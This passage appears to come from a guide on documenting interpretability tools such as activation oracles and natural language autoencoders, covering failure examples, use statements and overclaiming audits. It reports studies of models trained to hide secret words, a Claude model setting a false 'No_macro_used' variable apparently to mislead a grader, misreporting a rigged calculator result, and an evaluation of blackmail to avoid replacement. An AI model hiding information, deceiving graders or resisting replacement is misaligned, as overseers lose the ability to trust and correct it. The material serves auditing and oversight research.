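*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models that each hid one of 20 words, with 6,000 samples per oracle. When an oracle wrote a wrong answer in its own words, the answer contained any of the 20 words at most 2% of the time. Typical wrong answers were "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing at all. When the researchers instead had the oracle score each of the 20 words, it ranked the right one first in 32% to 48% of these same cases, compared with 5% for guessing. An example of this failure can therefore include the advice that users who can list the possible answers should have the oracle choose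 among them.

An oracle can also learn not to report what a model is hiding. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the suspected model's own activations, as an auditor might reasonably do, makes matters worse. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a hidden word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without ever saying it. Then they trained oracles on activations from these copies and asked the oracles to name the hidden words.

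| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

The word still reached the oracle. A simple probe could detect it in the oracle's later layers, and undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers made the oracle more likely to say the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the leaf model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse. The oracles were often confident when they were wrong, so users can't judge an answer by how confident the oracle is.

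These results cover five words and one model, and the gap was smaller for copies also trained to refuse direct questions. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for a secret that a model acquired naturally. But the example is worth including in any release that comes with training code, because it shows a mistake that a careful user would make.

### Right answers obtained the wrong way

A correct answer can also mislead if the explainer didn't get it from the model's internal state. This happens, for example, through text inversion, or answering from the nearby words. About 600,000 of the released oracles' million training examples give them practice at this by having them identify the words just before or after an activation.

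Jakkli and colleagues looked for text inversion by asking the oracle why Qwen3-32B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. They gave it activations from only a few tokens around the turning point, usually the word "Wait". About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed answers that a language model could also give from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 answers from 2,300 turning points.

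They then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to turn back, while keeping the tokens that the oracle read the same. In one case, the original reasoning used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer correctly changed to match, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because "units digit" appeared immediately before the tokens it was reading. Across the 15 edited cases, every correct change repeated a keyword from that position.

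NLAs can also rely on nearby text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, its explanations contained word-for-word quotations averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for their ordinary NLA.

Text inversion can't help when the nearby text is identical in two situations and only the model's state differs. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary fact. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool and the other gave only its area. They collected 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in either version, and asked the oracle whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never named the missing fact in 54 tries. The oracle may not be the only cause of these failures,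 since Bauer and colleagues, who reuse the test, describe the model itself as not recognising that a fact is missing.

An explainer is also a language model with its own knowledge. Qwen models avoid or misreport subjects that the Chinese government censors, so Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle what the model was hiding about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs. The oracle gave relevant answers, but it had started as a copy of Qwen, and on the first two subjects it sometimes did better without activations. An ordinary Qwen model that read only the conversation did about as well as the oracle on most of the prompts. The researchers suspect that training had loosened the oracle's own censorship. The example is very clear, but with only three prompts it is more an anecdote than a measurement.

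In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) created the same problem on purpose. They trained an explainer on invented facts about imaginary people, then gave it activations from a model that had never been trained on those facts. The explainer attributed the invented facts to that model 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact. Each type had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers probably matched the invented facts by chance.

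Luck alone can produce convincing successes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA tried to identify words hidden in fine-tuned models, and did unusually well on "book". It also mentioned "book" in 40% of its explanations of models that were hiding something else. Suppose that there are 20 equally likely words and that the NLA always mentions "book" when it is the right one. The chance that "book" is right, given that the NLA mentions it, is then

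$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.95} \approx 12\%$$

A README that showed only the correct "book" would make the NLA look like a mind-reader.

### Drawing failures at random

Teams that choose failures by hand will probably prefer ones that are harmless, funny or easy to explain. Even an honest choice can mislead. One failure among a dozen successes suggests that errors are rare, and a blatant one suggests that they are obvious. Random drawing avoids both problems:

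1. Describe a pool of inputs that resembles what users will bring, and run the released checkpoint on all of it.
2. Draw outputs at random and publish the random seed.
3. Label each output as correct or as one of the four kinds of failure, with a person checking some of the labels.
4. Print the first few failures of each kind in the order drawn, each with its rate and the number of outputs behind it.

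The pool's description matters because the rate depends on what the pool contains. Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle's accuracy could differ tenfold from one secret word to another, so a pool with two or three words could make the same oracle look excellent or useless. The number of outputs matters too. A vagueness rate of 49.4% from 77 answers has a 95% interval of about 39% to 60%, even if the answers were independent.

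The rate also needs a unit. Denamganaï cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that nearly every NLA explanation contains some claim that the surrounding context contradicts. The failure rate per explanation is therefore close to 100%, which doesn't help users decide which parts to believe. For NLAs it is better to sample individual claims and show each one inside its full explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a good format for this, a table that breaks one explanation into its claims and lists whether each is true, how detailed it is, and how often it recurs in the explanations of earlier tokens. Recurring claims are more likely to be true, so readers can also use recurrence to judge which claims to trust. A release could print ten such tables for explanations drawn at random.

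Random drawing often misses rare failures. In 20 outputs, the chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time is only $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. If the team knows of a rare failure that could do serious harm, such as the blind spot for hidden words, it should add an example and label it as hand-picked.

### Pairing each failure with a similar success

A failure is most instructive beside a success that looks the same. The test with missing facts supplies such a pair, although the counts take some working out. The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the phrases when the problem was complete, which is 32 of 54. Its answer differed in only one case when the problem was incomplete, so it must have reported missing information for 31 to 33 of those phrases as well. A team could fill several pages with these correct answers, and nothing in them would reveal that the oracle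 gave the same answers when they were wrong. An entry in a README could read:

> The oracle answered "Yes, the model is missing information" for about 59% of test phrases when a fact was missing, and for 59% when nothing was missing. It never named the missing fact (0 of 54). This answer is therefore not evidence that information is missing, but users can check by reading the prompt.

When a release shows a right output beside a wrong one, it should include anything that helps users tell them apart. Torrielli and colleagues show two answers, one right and one wrong, from an oracle reading a model that hides the word "blue". Asked how confident it was, the oracle replied 100% both times. When the researchers sampled the question twenty times, 75% of the samples agreed on the right answer, but only 10% agreed on the wrong one. Users can learn from this pair to ignore the oracle's stated confidence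 and ask again. But repetition would probably not expose the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found, because those oracles tended to be confident in the wrong word.

### What users can check

Each example should also show whether users could have caught the failure themselves, because that determines what they can safely do with similar output.

| Output | How a user can check it |
|---|---|
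| A name, number or quotation from the input | Compare it with the text |
| A theme of the input | Compare it with the text, and ask whether it would fit most other texts |
| What the model will write next | Let the model continue several times |
| An answer that nearby text or general knowledge could supply | Ask the same question without the activation, and ask a language model that has only the text |
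| No mention of a suspected property | Train a probe, if labelled examples exist |
| A belief or motive | No direct check; look for support from a different method |

The last row covers the claims that auditors care about most, and for these a team often can't tell whether an output is a failure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph, which traces how features influence an output, supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That reading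 is sensible, but no text or graph could confirm it.

Such a case shouldn't be listed as a failure or a success. A release can print it under a separate heading for outputs that nobody could verify, with the evidence for each part. If users see only failures that somebody caught by comparing an explanation with the text, they may assume that an explanation without such errors is also right about motives.

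### Will the examples put users off?

A team might worry that a few vivid failures will drive people away from a tool that is useful on average. Someone who has read about the three names for Jonn Hart may never open the NLA again. The worry is reasonable, because an explanation can contain many errors and still be informative. At least three-quarters of the claims in the released NLAs' explanations lacked support. Yet when Lek and colleagues gave a judge model only explanations from these NLAs, it answered questions about the source text with 79% to 86% accuracy and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

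The released oracles also had successes in the March tests. On 15 questions that each gave four possible reasons for a change in the model's reasoning, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few tokens. When the researchers slightly pushed the model's activations towards a pirate theme, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text. A list of only failures would lead users to ignore the oracle where it helps.

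Releases should keep their failure examples and print failure rates and successes beside them. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, specific notes about an AI's weak spots barely changed people's ratings of it, so the risk of putting users off may be smaller than teams fear. The users most likely to leave are those who wanted the tool for something it can't do.

Failure examples also go out of date, and old ones can make a newer version look worse than it is. In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues published an improved training recipe for oracles along with AObench, which tests for the problems Jakkli and colleagues had found. The main change was a new set of training questions, written to be hard to answer from the text alone. They also supplied activations from five layers and made the injected activations stronger. Across these changes, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from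 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers, on a scale where 0 is chance, rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and write that the oracles "still hallucinate frequently". They also warn that the judge models are noisy. The 84.6% score is an average of four tests, including the ones on missing facts and hidden numbers, so users can't read it as the share of statements that are true. On specificity, the improved oracles still score much closer to chance than to perfect.

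These figures describe the retrained oracles, and anyone still using the original ones will still get the original failures. So each example needs the date and the name of the checkpoint that produced it. When a new version comes out, the team can run it on the same pool of inputs and print the old and new outputs together, including any that got worse.

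## Writing recommended-use statements

Users who have seen a tool's scores and some of its mistakes still have to decide what to do with the next output. A recommended-use statement should tell them, as far as the evidence allows, which conclusions each kind of output supports, how to run the tool so that those conclusions hold, and which uses the team advises against.

### From an output to a conclusion

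*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about the inside of a model using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest step covers correlations, where one thing tends to occur with another. The middle step covers the effects of interventions, where changing one thing changes another. The top step covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one step does not support a claim on a higher one.

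The worked example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. Suppose a researcher collects activations from prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and finds that the activations at one layer predict whether the model refused. This supports the sentence "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal", because an earlier layer might encode something else, such as the presence of violent words, that affects both the activations and the refusal.

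Next, the researcher overwrites the activation with a fixed value, and the model refuses more often. This result supports the statement "intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions". But other parts of the model might produce the same effect, so the researcher can't claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism. The result also doesn't show that the intervention would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals).

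Finally, the researcher takes one jailbroken prompt that the model complied with and asks what change to the activation would have made it refuse. A good answer supports a claim about that run, but not about other prompts.

For this last kind of evidence, Joshi and colleagues require a model of what stays fixed while one thing changes, and they regard most counterfactual claims in interpretability as intervention results stated in stronger language. For a question about a specified list of numbers, it seems mostly enough to rerun the language model on the same prompt, with the same random seed and one activation changed. But auditors usually ask about concepts, such as whether the model would have complied if it hadn't believed that the user was a doctor. Nobody knows how to change only that belief, so a careful statement describes the edit and doesn't mention the belief.

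The table applies the ladder to outputs that a user might get when studying refusal.

| Output | Evidence behind it | Supported sentence | Unsupported sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | The probe predicts refusal on new prompts | "Refusal is decodable from layer 12 on prompts like these." | "The model decides to refuse at layer 12." |
| SAE feature labelled "refusal" | The label predicts where the feature is active | "This feature tends to be active on text that fits the label." | "This feature is the model's concept of refusal." |
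| The same feature, strengthened by the user | Refusals became more common | "Strengthening this feature increased refusals on the tested prompts." | "This feature is how the model refuses." |
| Explainer text: the model refused because it suspected a test | The text helps to rebuild the activation | "The explainer described this activation as suspicion of a test." | "The model refused because it suspected a test." |

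The probe row is there because a model can contain information that it makes little use of. Joshi and colleagues recall that probes could read parts of speech from BERT, an early language model, with more than 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

Some common verbs, such as "encodes", are also best avoided. Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" on the top step of the ladder in the codebook they used to classify claims in papers, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a correlation. If the same specialists can read the word both ways, users of a README will too. "Is decodable from" avoids this ambiguity.

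A recommended-use statement can be stronger if someone has tested the explainer's claim by intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even answers earned a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team took the NLA's explanation at one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activation. Odd answers were more common after this change than after a random one. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to output a word from the edit.

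This result supports a statement such as "changing what the explanation describes changed the answer in this set-up", but not much more, because the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

Explanations of causes need top-step evidence, and Bazzani and Mossing built a test that supplies it. They showed Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with the correct option marked in the first 30 and a wrong one marked in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading hint and asked again to find out whether the hint had caused the error. A judge model then read the NLA's explanation and tried to distinguish errors caused by the hint from other errors. The judge's results improved early in training, but neither longer training nor a better recipe raised them much after that.

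The NLA paper contains a test that looks almost the same, but it measures only whether explanations report that the marks are on wrong answers, which is a fact about the text. A team that cited a good score on such a test to support "the model answered B because of the hint" would be using evidence about the text to support a claim about what caused the model's answer. For now, a recommended-use statement for an NLA should tell users not to rely on the word "because" in an explanation.

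### Rules for reading an NLA

In effect, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read for themes, trust claims more when they recur, check claims against the text, confirm findings by an independent method, and treat awareness scores as relative. Each recommendation has some evidence behind it but can fail.

Reading for themes has the broadest support. Thematic claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA held up much more often than claims about details. Lek and colleagues' results for the released NLAs are consistent with this. A judge model could usually answer questions about the source text from the explanations, even though they were full of unsupported claims.

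However, the rule discards some information. Lek and colleagues give the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which share a theme but differ in who lent the book. They retrained NLAs on three open models and had a judge answer questions about closely matched texts like these. On a geometric average, the judge gave the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times as much probability when it read the explanation for the text in question as when it read the explanation for the matched text. So the specifics do carry information, but a user can't easily tell which ones to believe.

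A more serious weakness is that "deception" also counts as a theme, but the evidence for the rule covers only claims about the input text. The instruction should read "themes of the text". Otherwise, auditors will take it as permission to believe the most alarming word in an explanation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recurrence by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more often true. But neighbouring activations are similar, so agreement among their ten explanations is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones. An NLA that overuses a word will also repeat it whether or not it is right. The team's study of the model that switched languages included a useful control for this. Across five transcripts, explanations kept mentioning the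 language the model was about to switch to, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

Relying on recurrence can also lead users to reject true claims, because some information appears in only one place. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations of models hiding a secret word mentioned it far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. For made-up records, explanations were about equally likely to mention the fabrication at any activation in the fabricated passage. Ignoring every claim that didn't recur would therefore work reasonably well for the fabrications but badly for the secret words.

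Checking an explanation against the transcript takes little effort and settles whether its names, numbers and quotations are correct. But it doesn't test claims about the model's intentions. Those claims all remain after a user crosses out everything the transcript contradicts, so the edited explanation may look more trustworthy than it is.

The strongest rule is that findings should be confirmed by an independent method. When an NLA's output suggested that Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian, the mention of vodka in the user's message was a possible explanation. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. When a calculator was rigged to return 492 instead of 491, the attribution graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the calculator replied.

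Every case study in the paper ended in corroboration, so readers can't tell how often such leads fail to be corroborated. A release document also has to define "independent". A second explanation from the same NLA isn't independent, and a second NLA trained on the same kind of starting text may share the first one's errors. For people who have only the public weights, the most practical check is to change the prompt and run the model again.

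The rule about awareness scores rests on three experiments with Opus 4.6. The NLA-based score was higher on evaluations than on ordinary use. On all six evaluations tested, it rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. When Claude made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the score never rose, although several of the drops were within the noise. The score therefore moves in the right direction but isn't calibrated.

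Even comparisons between scores can mislead. In an evaluation that tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the NLA-based score was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. This is probably because the 50 randomly chosen tokens mostly missed the short passage where it said this. Ranking different evaluations by this score is therefore risky, and the safest comparison is between two versions of the same evaluation.

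On a model card, the rules could take up one paragraph:

> Use explanations to learn the themes of the text. Check every name, number and quotation in them against the transcript. Treat any statement about what the model wants, believes or plans as a lead until a test with a changed prompt or a different method supports it, even if the statement recurs. Compare awareness scores only between versions of the same evaluation, with the same number of sampled tokens.

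The recurrence test used the unreleased Opus 4.6 NLA. A team that wants to recommend recurrence for a public NLA should repeat the test on that NLA first, which would take only some short texts and a judge model.

### Settings, and what happens if users ignore them

Users of an SAE suite first have to choose an SAE. On the Gemma Scope 2 card, Google generally recommends a dictionary of 64k or 256k features and "medium" sparsity, meaning about 30 to 60 active features per activation. The other options range from 16k to a million features, and from 10 to 150 active features.

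Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* ties its advice to a purpose, which makes it more useful. It recommends a dictionary of about 262,000 features (listed as 256k on the card) with medium sparsity for finding features connected to a behaviour, though smaller ones may also work. For tracing circuits, it recommends transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate a step of the model's computation. Users may prefer 16k features for circuit tracing because the analysis can require a very large amount of computation.

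That drawback is the only consequence of a wrong choice that either document gives. Neither explains what will go wrong if a user who wants to find features chooses a small dictionary or very few active features. The card notes that the best setting may vary and refers readers to Neuronpedia to get a feel for the differences. But its sample code, which many users will start by copying, loads an SAE with 16k features and "small" sparsity, against both of the card's recommendations.

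This could matter to an auditor. With only 10 to 20 active features for each activation, a weakly present concept may not make the list. An auditor who runs the sample code and finds no feature for reward-model bias can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the setting hid it. A better instruction would put a number on the difference:

> The recommended starting point is 256k features and medium sparsity. Of 50 test concepts, X had no matching feature at this setting, and Y had none with 16k features and small sparsity. At either setting, a missing feature does not mean that the concept is missing.

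Google would have to measure X and Y, and the sample code should then load the recommended SAE.

A single setting can greatly affect how well an activation oracle works. Torrielli and colleagues trained one for Qwen3.6-27B on activations from three depths. It correctly identified secret words 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model (layer 48), but only 6% of the time with activations from halfway (layer 32). Both depths were in its training data, so a user would have no reason to avoid the worse one. Few people would ignore the instruction "Use layer 48; at layer 32, accuracy fell from 41% to 6%."

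One version of the code for attention, a standard operation inside the model, noticeably altered the activations collected from this model. The model's written answers stayed the same, so someone who tested the installation by chatting with the model would not notice the change. A release document should name the software versions that the team tested and include one activation for users to compare with their own.

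For yes-or-no questions, users need instructions to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" across several cases, and code that prints those probabilities. Bauer and colleagues report that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than chance. Yet the difference between the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Users who read only the word would miss most of what the oracle had detected.

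### When to accept an oracle's answer

Bauer and colleagues recommend their agreement rule, consensus sampling, for any oracle that people use to find specific facts. For every 1,000 questions on the secret-word task, requiring eight of ten samples to agree would give about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and leave 806 questions unanswered. Using a single answer for each question would give 466 right and 534 wrong.

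Whether this is a good trade depends on the user. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 and that acting on a wrong one costs $c$. Acting on every single answer is then worth $466 - 534c$, and following the consensus rule is worth $183 - 11c$. The rule is better when

$$c > \frac{466 - 183}{534 - 11} \approx 0.54$$

A user should apply the rule whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That includes anything that will go into an audit report, but probably not the work of a researcher who can test each suggested word in seconds. The rule also uses about 55 generations for each right answer it gives, compared with about two for single answers.

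The statement must also explain what the 806 "no answer" results mean. They don't mean "no secret", because every model in this kind of test has one, and on about 280 of them a single answer would have been right. Users are less likely to misread these results if the software prints "no consensus" than if it prints nothing.

A rule such as "accept an answer if eight of ten samples agree" is incomplete without a sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a low temperature, an oracle tends to give the same answer each time, so high agreement means little. Torrielli and colleagues found that the average gap between agreement and accuracy for the Qwen3-8B oracle was 33 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3 and about 6 at a temperature of 1. The best temperature differed between oracles and was as high as 2 for Qwen3.6-27B, so the same rule could be good advice for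 one oracle and bad advice for another.

In a comparison of five ways of estimating confidence on four oracles, the best choice depended on what the user already knew. The AUROC in this table measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| What the user has | Instruction | Result across the four oracles |
|---|---|---|
| A list of possible answers | Have the oracle score each one | Right 53% to 65% of the time, compared with 22% to 43% for free text; AUROC 0.92 to 0.96 |
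| No list, but a few cases with known answers | Sample 20 answers, at a temperature chosen on the known cases | Five known words were enough to choose it |
| Neither | Sample 20 answers at temperature 1, and check those with the most agreement first | AUROC 0.72 to 0.89 |
| A confidence figure written by the oracle | Ignore it | AUROC 0.40 to 0.53 |

The oracle for Gemma-2-9B gave its confidence as "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher confidence figures on average when it was wrong. It is therefore easy to justify telling users to ignore the written figure.

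Scoring a list needs its own warning, because the method always returns something from the list, and in these tests the list always included the right word. An auditor who lists 20 suspected motives will get one of them back even if the real motive isn't on the list. As Torrielli and colleagues point out, auditors looking for a hidden objective usually have neither a list nor known cases, which is the hardest situation. For them, confidence is useful mainly for deciding which answers to check first.

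### Ruling out a use

Statements of supported use should be as narrow as the tests behind them. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration offer a template in *Evaluating Explainability*, which proposes a card for explanation features in medical devices. One entry, the context of use, names the audience, the task and the model. Another lists the method's assumptions and the specific conditions in which it fails.

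Their case study shows why the conditions matter. They tested heatmaps that highlight the parts of a synthetic breast scan that a lesion detector relied on. Lowering the radiation dose or rotating the image changed the heatmaps noticeably, but the detector's accuracy stayed stable. A radiologist who knew this would not take a changed heatmap as a sign that the detector had become less reliable.

Bauer and colleagues supply most of a supported-use statement for oracles. They consider oracles best for complex, open-ended questions about activations, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but admit that users can often get the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning. That caveat belongs in the statement so that users with a readable transcript know to start there.

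Unsupported uses are harder to word. In their ethics section, Torrielli and colleagues describe their released models and data as "meant for research use", and many releases carry a similar line. That line rules out almost nothing, since an audit before a launch and a trial run of a monitor on real traffic are both research. Users also can't learn from it which mistake the team is worried about. The same section has a much better warning, that a system relying on calibrated scores will still act on a confident wrong answer.

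An entry is more likely to change what people do if it names the use, gives the reason, and describes a test that would change the advice. For the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, "for research use" could become:

> The tests support using the oracle to rank a list of possible secret words, for copies of Qwen3.6-27B trained to hide one word, with activations from layer 48. The right word came first in 53% of 6,000 samples, compared with 5% expected from guessing. The tests do not support concluding that a model hides nothing, because every model tested had a secret and the oracle named it in only 23% of its free-text answers. This advice will change if the oracle finds at least 95% of secrets in a new test and reports none in models without secrets. The tests also do not support accepting or rejecting an answer because of the confidence figure that the oracle writes, since wrong answers had higher figures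 on average. This advice will change if right answers get clearly higher figures on words not used in training.

The 95% is only an example, and a team should choose its own threshold before running the test. If the team commits to a threshold, a user who badly wants to clear a model can run the test instead of ignoring the ban. The team also has a reason to revisit the entry when a new version comes out, so that old prohibitions don't pile up until nobody reads them.

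Some uses have no adequate test yet. For example, no current test can confirm an explainer's account of a motive that arose naturally, and the entry should say so. Success on models with implanted motives would be encouraging, but it wouldn't be enough to lift the restriction on that use.

Code can enforce a rule better than prose can. A library could return "no consensus" by default, block users from loading a layer on which the oracle failed its tests, or leave out the written confidence figure. Users could override any of these, but only deliberately.

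### Leads and verdicts

Much of this advice rests on the distinction between using a tool to generate hypotheses and using it to reach verdicts. Users who treat a tool's output as a verdict stop investigating, instead of checking it against other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that auditors use NLAs as a convenient source of hypotheses, then validate these with other methods, which may require more resources.

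Nobody seems to have measured how well users follow this recommendation. In the Russian case, the researchers clearly did, since the NLA pointed to a fault in the training data and they looked for it and found it. An audit of Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case. The model had instructions not to use macros, but it used one and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to "True". NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

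The transcript alone shows that the model broke the rule and that the variable was false, but the evidence that it intended to mislead comes only from the NLA. The paper's follow-up experiment, which used odd and even numbers and a different model, makes that interpretation more plausible but doesn't confirm it for this transcript. An audit report should therefore present the macro and the variable as findings and the intention to mislead as a lead to investigate.

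People are especially likely to treat a lead as a conclusion when it concerns a model's unspoken thoughts. Bazzani and Mossing write that researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. NLAs are most valuable in such cases, but the transcript also offers the least evidence to check them against. If no other method is available to test the lead, people may repeat it until it sounds established.

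Automation can remove the distinction. Torrielli and colleagues describe the decisions people want to use oracles for. An auditor flags or releases a model, and a monitoring system lets a response through or removes it, depending on whether a score passes a threshold. No one treats the output as a hypothesis at any stage. "For hypothesis generation only" has no practical meaning in such a system unless the statement also specifies who must look at a flagged case before anything happens to it.

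An auditor can also treat the absence of a lead as a verdict without meaning to. An auditor with a limited budget investigates only the cases that the tool flags, which in effect clears the rest. A recommended-use statement can counter this by telling auditors to set aside part of their time for cases that the tool did not flag.

Hypotheses can also distract users from simpler checks. In the audit of the model with the chocolate recipes, agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the incriminating documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction from that strategy. If an easy, direct check is available, the statement should tell users to run it first.

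The rule is easiest to enforce when it applies to what people write down. A team could ask users to record four things for every claim that started with the tool: the tool's exact output, the check they ran, its result, and how they would have worded the claim without the tool. For the macro case, the last entry would read "the model used a macro and set a variable stating that it had not". If the final report claims more than that, the record should include the evidence for the stronger claim.

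## Checking the wording for overclaiming and underclaiming

A release can contain sound measurements and still mislead people through its wording. "The probe detects deception" and "the probe gave deceptive transcripts higher scores than honest ones in our test" could describe the same result, but an engineer would act on them differently. Wording overclaims when it goes beyond the evidence and underclaims when it falls short of it. Two audits from 2026 give some idea of how common overclaiming is in interpretability papers. Nobody seems to have counted cases of underclaiming, though researchers have documented individual ones well.

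### Two audits of interpretability papers

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. The papers date from 2021 to 2026 and come from major conferences, their workshops and preprint servers. The team chose papers to cover the main methods but did not draw a formal sample. They graded each claim twice on the causal ladder, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording implies. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher step than its method.

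| Gap | Claims | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 (46.5%) | The wording matches the method |
| One step | 76 (41.1%) | An experiment that replaces activations, presented as finding "the circuit" |
| Two steps | 23 (12.4%) | A probe's accuracy, presented as showing what the model "encodes" |

Of the 185 claims with valid grades, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), which suggests that authors don't use strong verbs just to save space. Papers on circuit discovery averaged 64% and applied papers 35%, although there were only seven applied papers.

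Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main grades under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then regraded every claim from the same codebook. Their results differed widely, with DeepSeek V3 finding gaps in 34% of claims and Mistral Large in 66%. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. All seven models agreed on whether a gap existed for just under half of the claims. Krippendorff's alpha for the wording grades was 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), below the 0.6 that the team had set in advance as substantial agreement. People adjudicated only about 25 of the claims.

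The result also depends on how strictly one reads ordinary phrases. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose gap came only from the word "the" or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%. Reading "encodes" as a word for a correlation, as they do in their own checklist, would also remove some of the two-step gaps. "Roughly half" is a fair summary as long as it refers to claims that a reader *could* take as stronger than the evidence.

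Joshi and colleagues say that the audit measures loose terminology. They did not test whether the findings were correct or whether the authors intended the stronger reading, and they ask people not to cite the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One of their anonymous examples is a paper that describes "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. The phrase overstates what the method can show, but several groups have replicated the findings.

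The second audit looked for missing assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers should state the conditions under which a causal claim follows from their experiment. Suppose researchers copy the activations of ten components from one run of a model into another, and the answer changes. They can conclude that these ten components are the mechanism only if no other part of the model also produces the behaviour, and if the copying didn't activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

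Lin and Liu hand-picked ten papers from four lines of research, and one coder graded them. None had a section stating its assumptions, though six partly discussed them. Five used a validation score in place of the assumptions, and three more partly did so. For example, a team might show that strengthening an SAE feature changes a model's behaviour. That supports the claim that the feature matters, but not that it is one of the basic units in which the model works. The two papers that kept validation and assumptions separate were mainly about the failures of existing methods.

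Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Again, none had an assumptions section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a validation score, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa (also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for whether the authors disclosed their assumptions. A later recoding agreed even less with the settled grades, with kappas of 0.25 and 0.08.

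The people who coded the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An assumptions section would be in the body of a paper, so finding none in 30 abstracts is almost no evidence that the papers lack one. Finding none in the other ten papers is better evidence because that coder searched the main text, but ten hand-picked papers can't establish a rate for the field.

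Both audits cover papers, and nobody has audited model cards, READMEs or demo pages, where the rate could be higher or lower. A card like kitft's might score well on a count of verbs because it makes so few claims about causes, while an announcement has more room for striking verbs and less for qualifications. Substitution probably occurs in model cards too, since a card whose only evidence is a reconstruction score encourages readers to treat that score as proof that the explanations are true. A count of verbs would also miss the most common fault of current cards, which is omitting the limits altogether.

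Neither audit was designed to find underclaiming. Joshi and colleagues define the gap as

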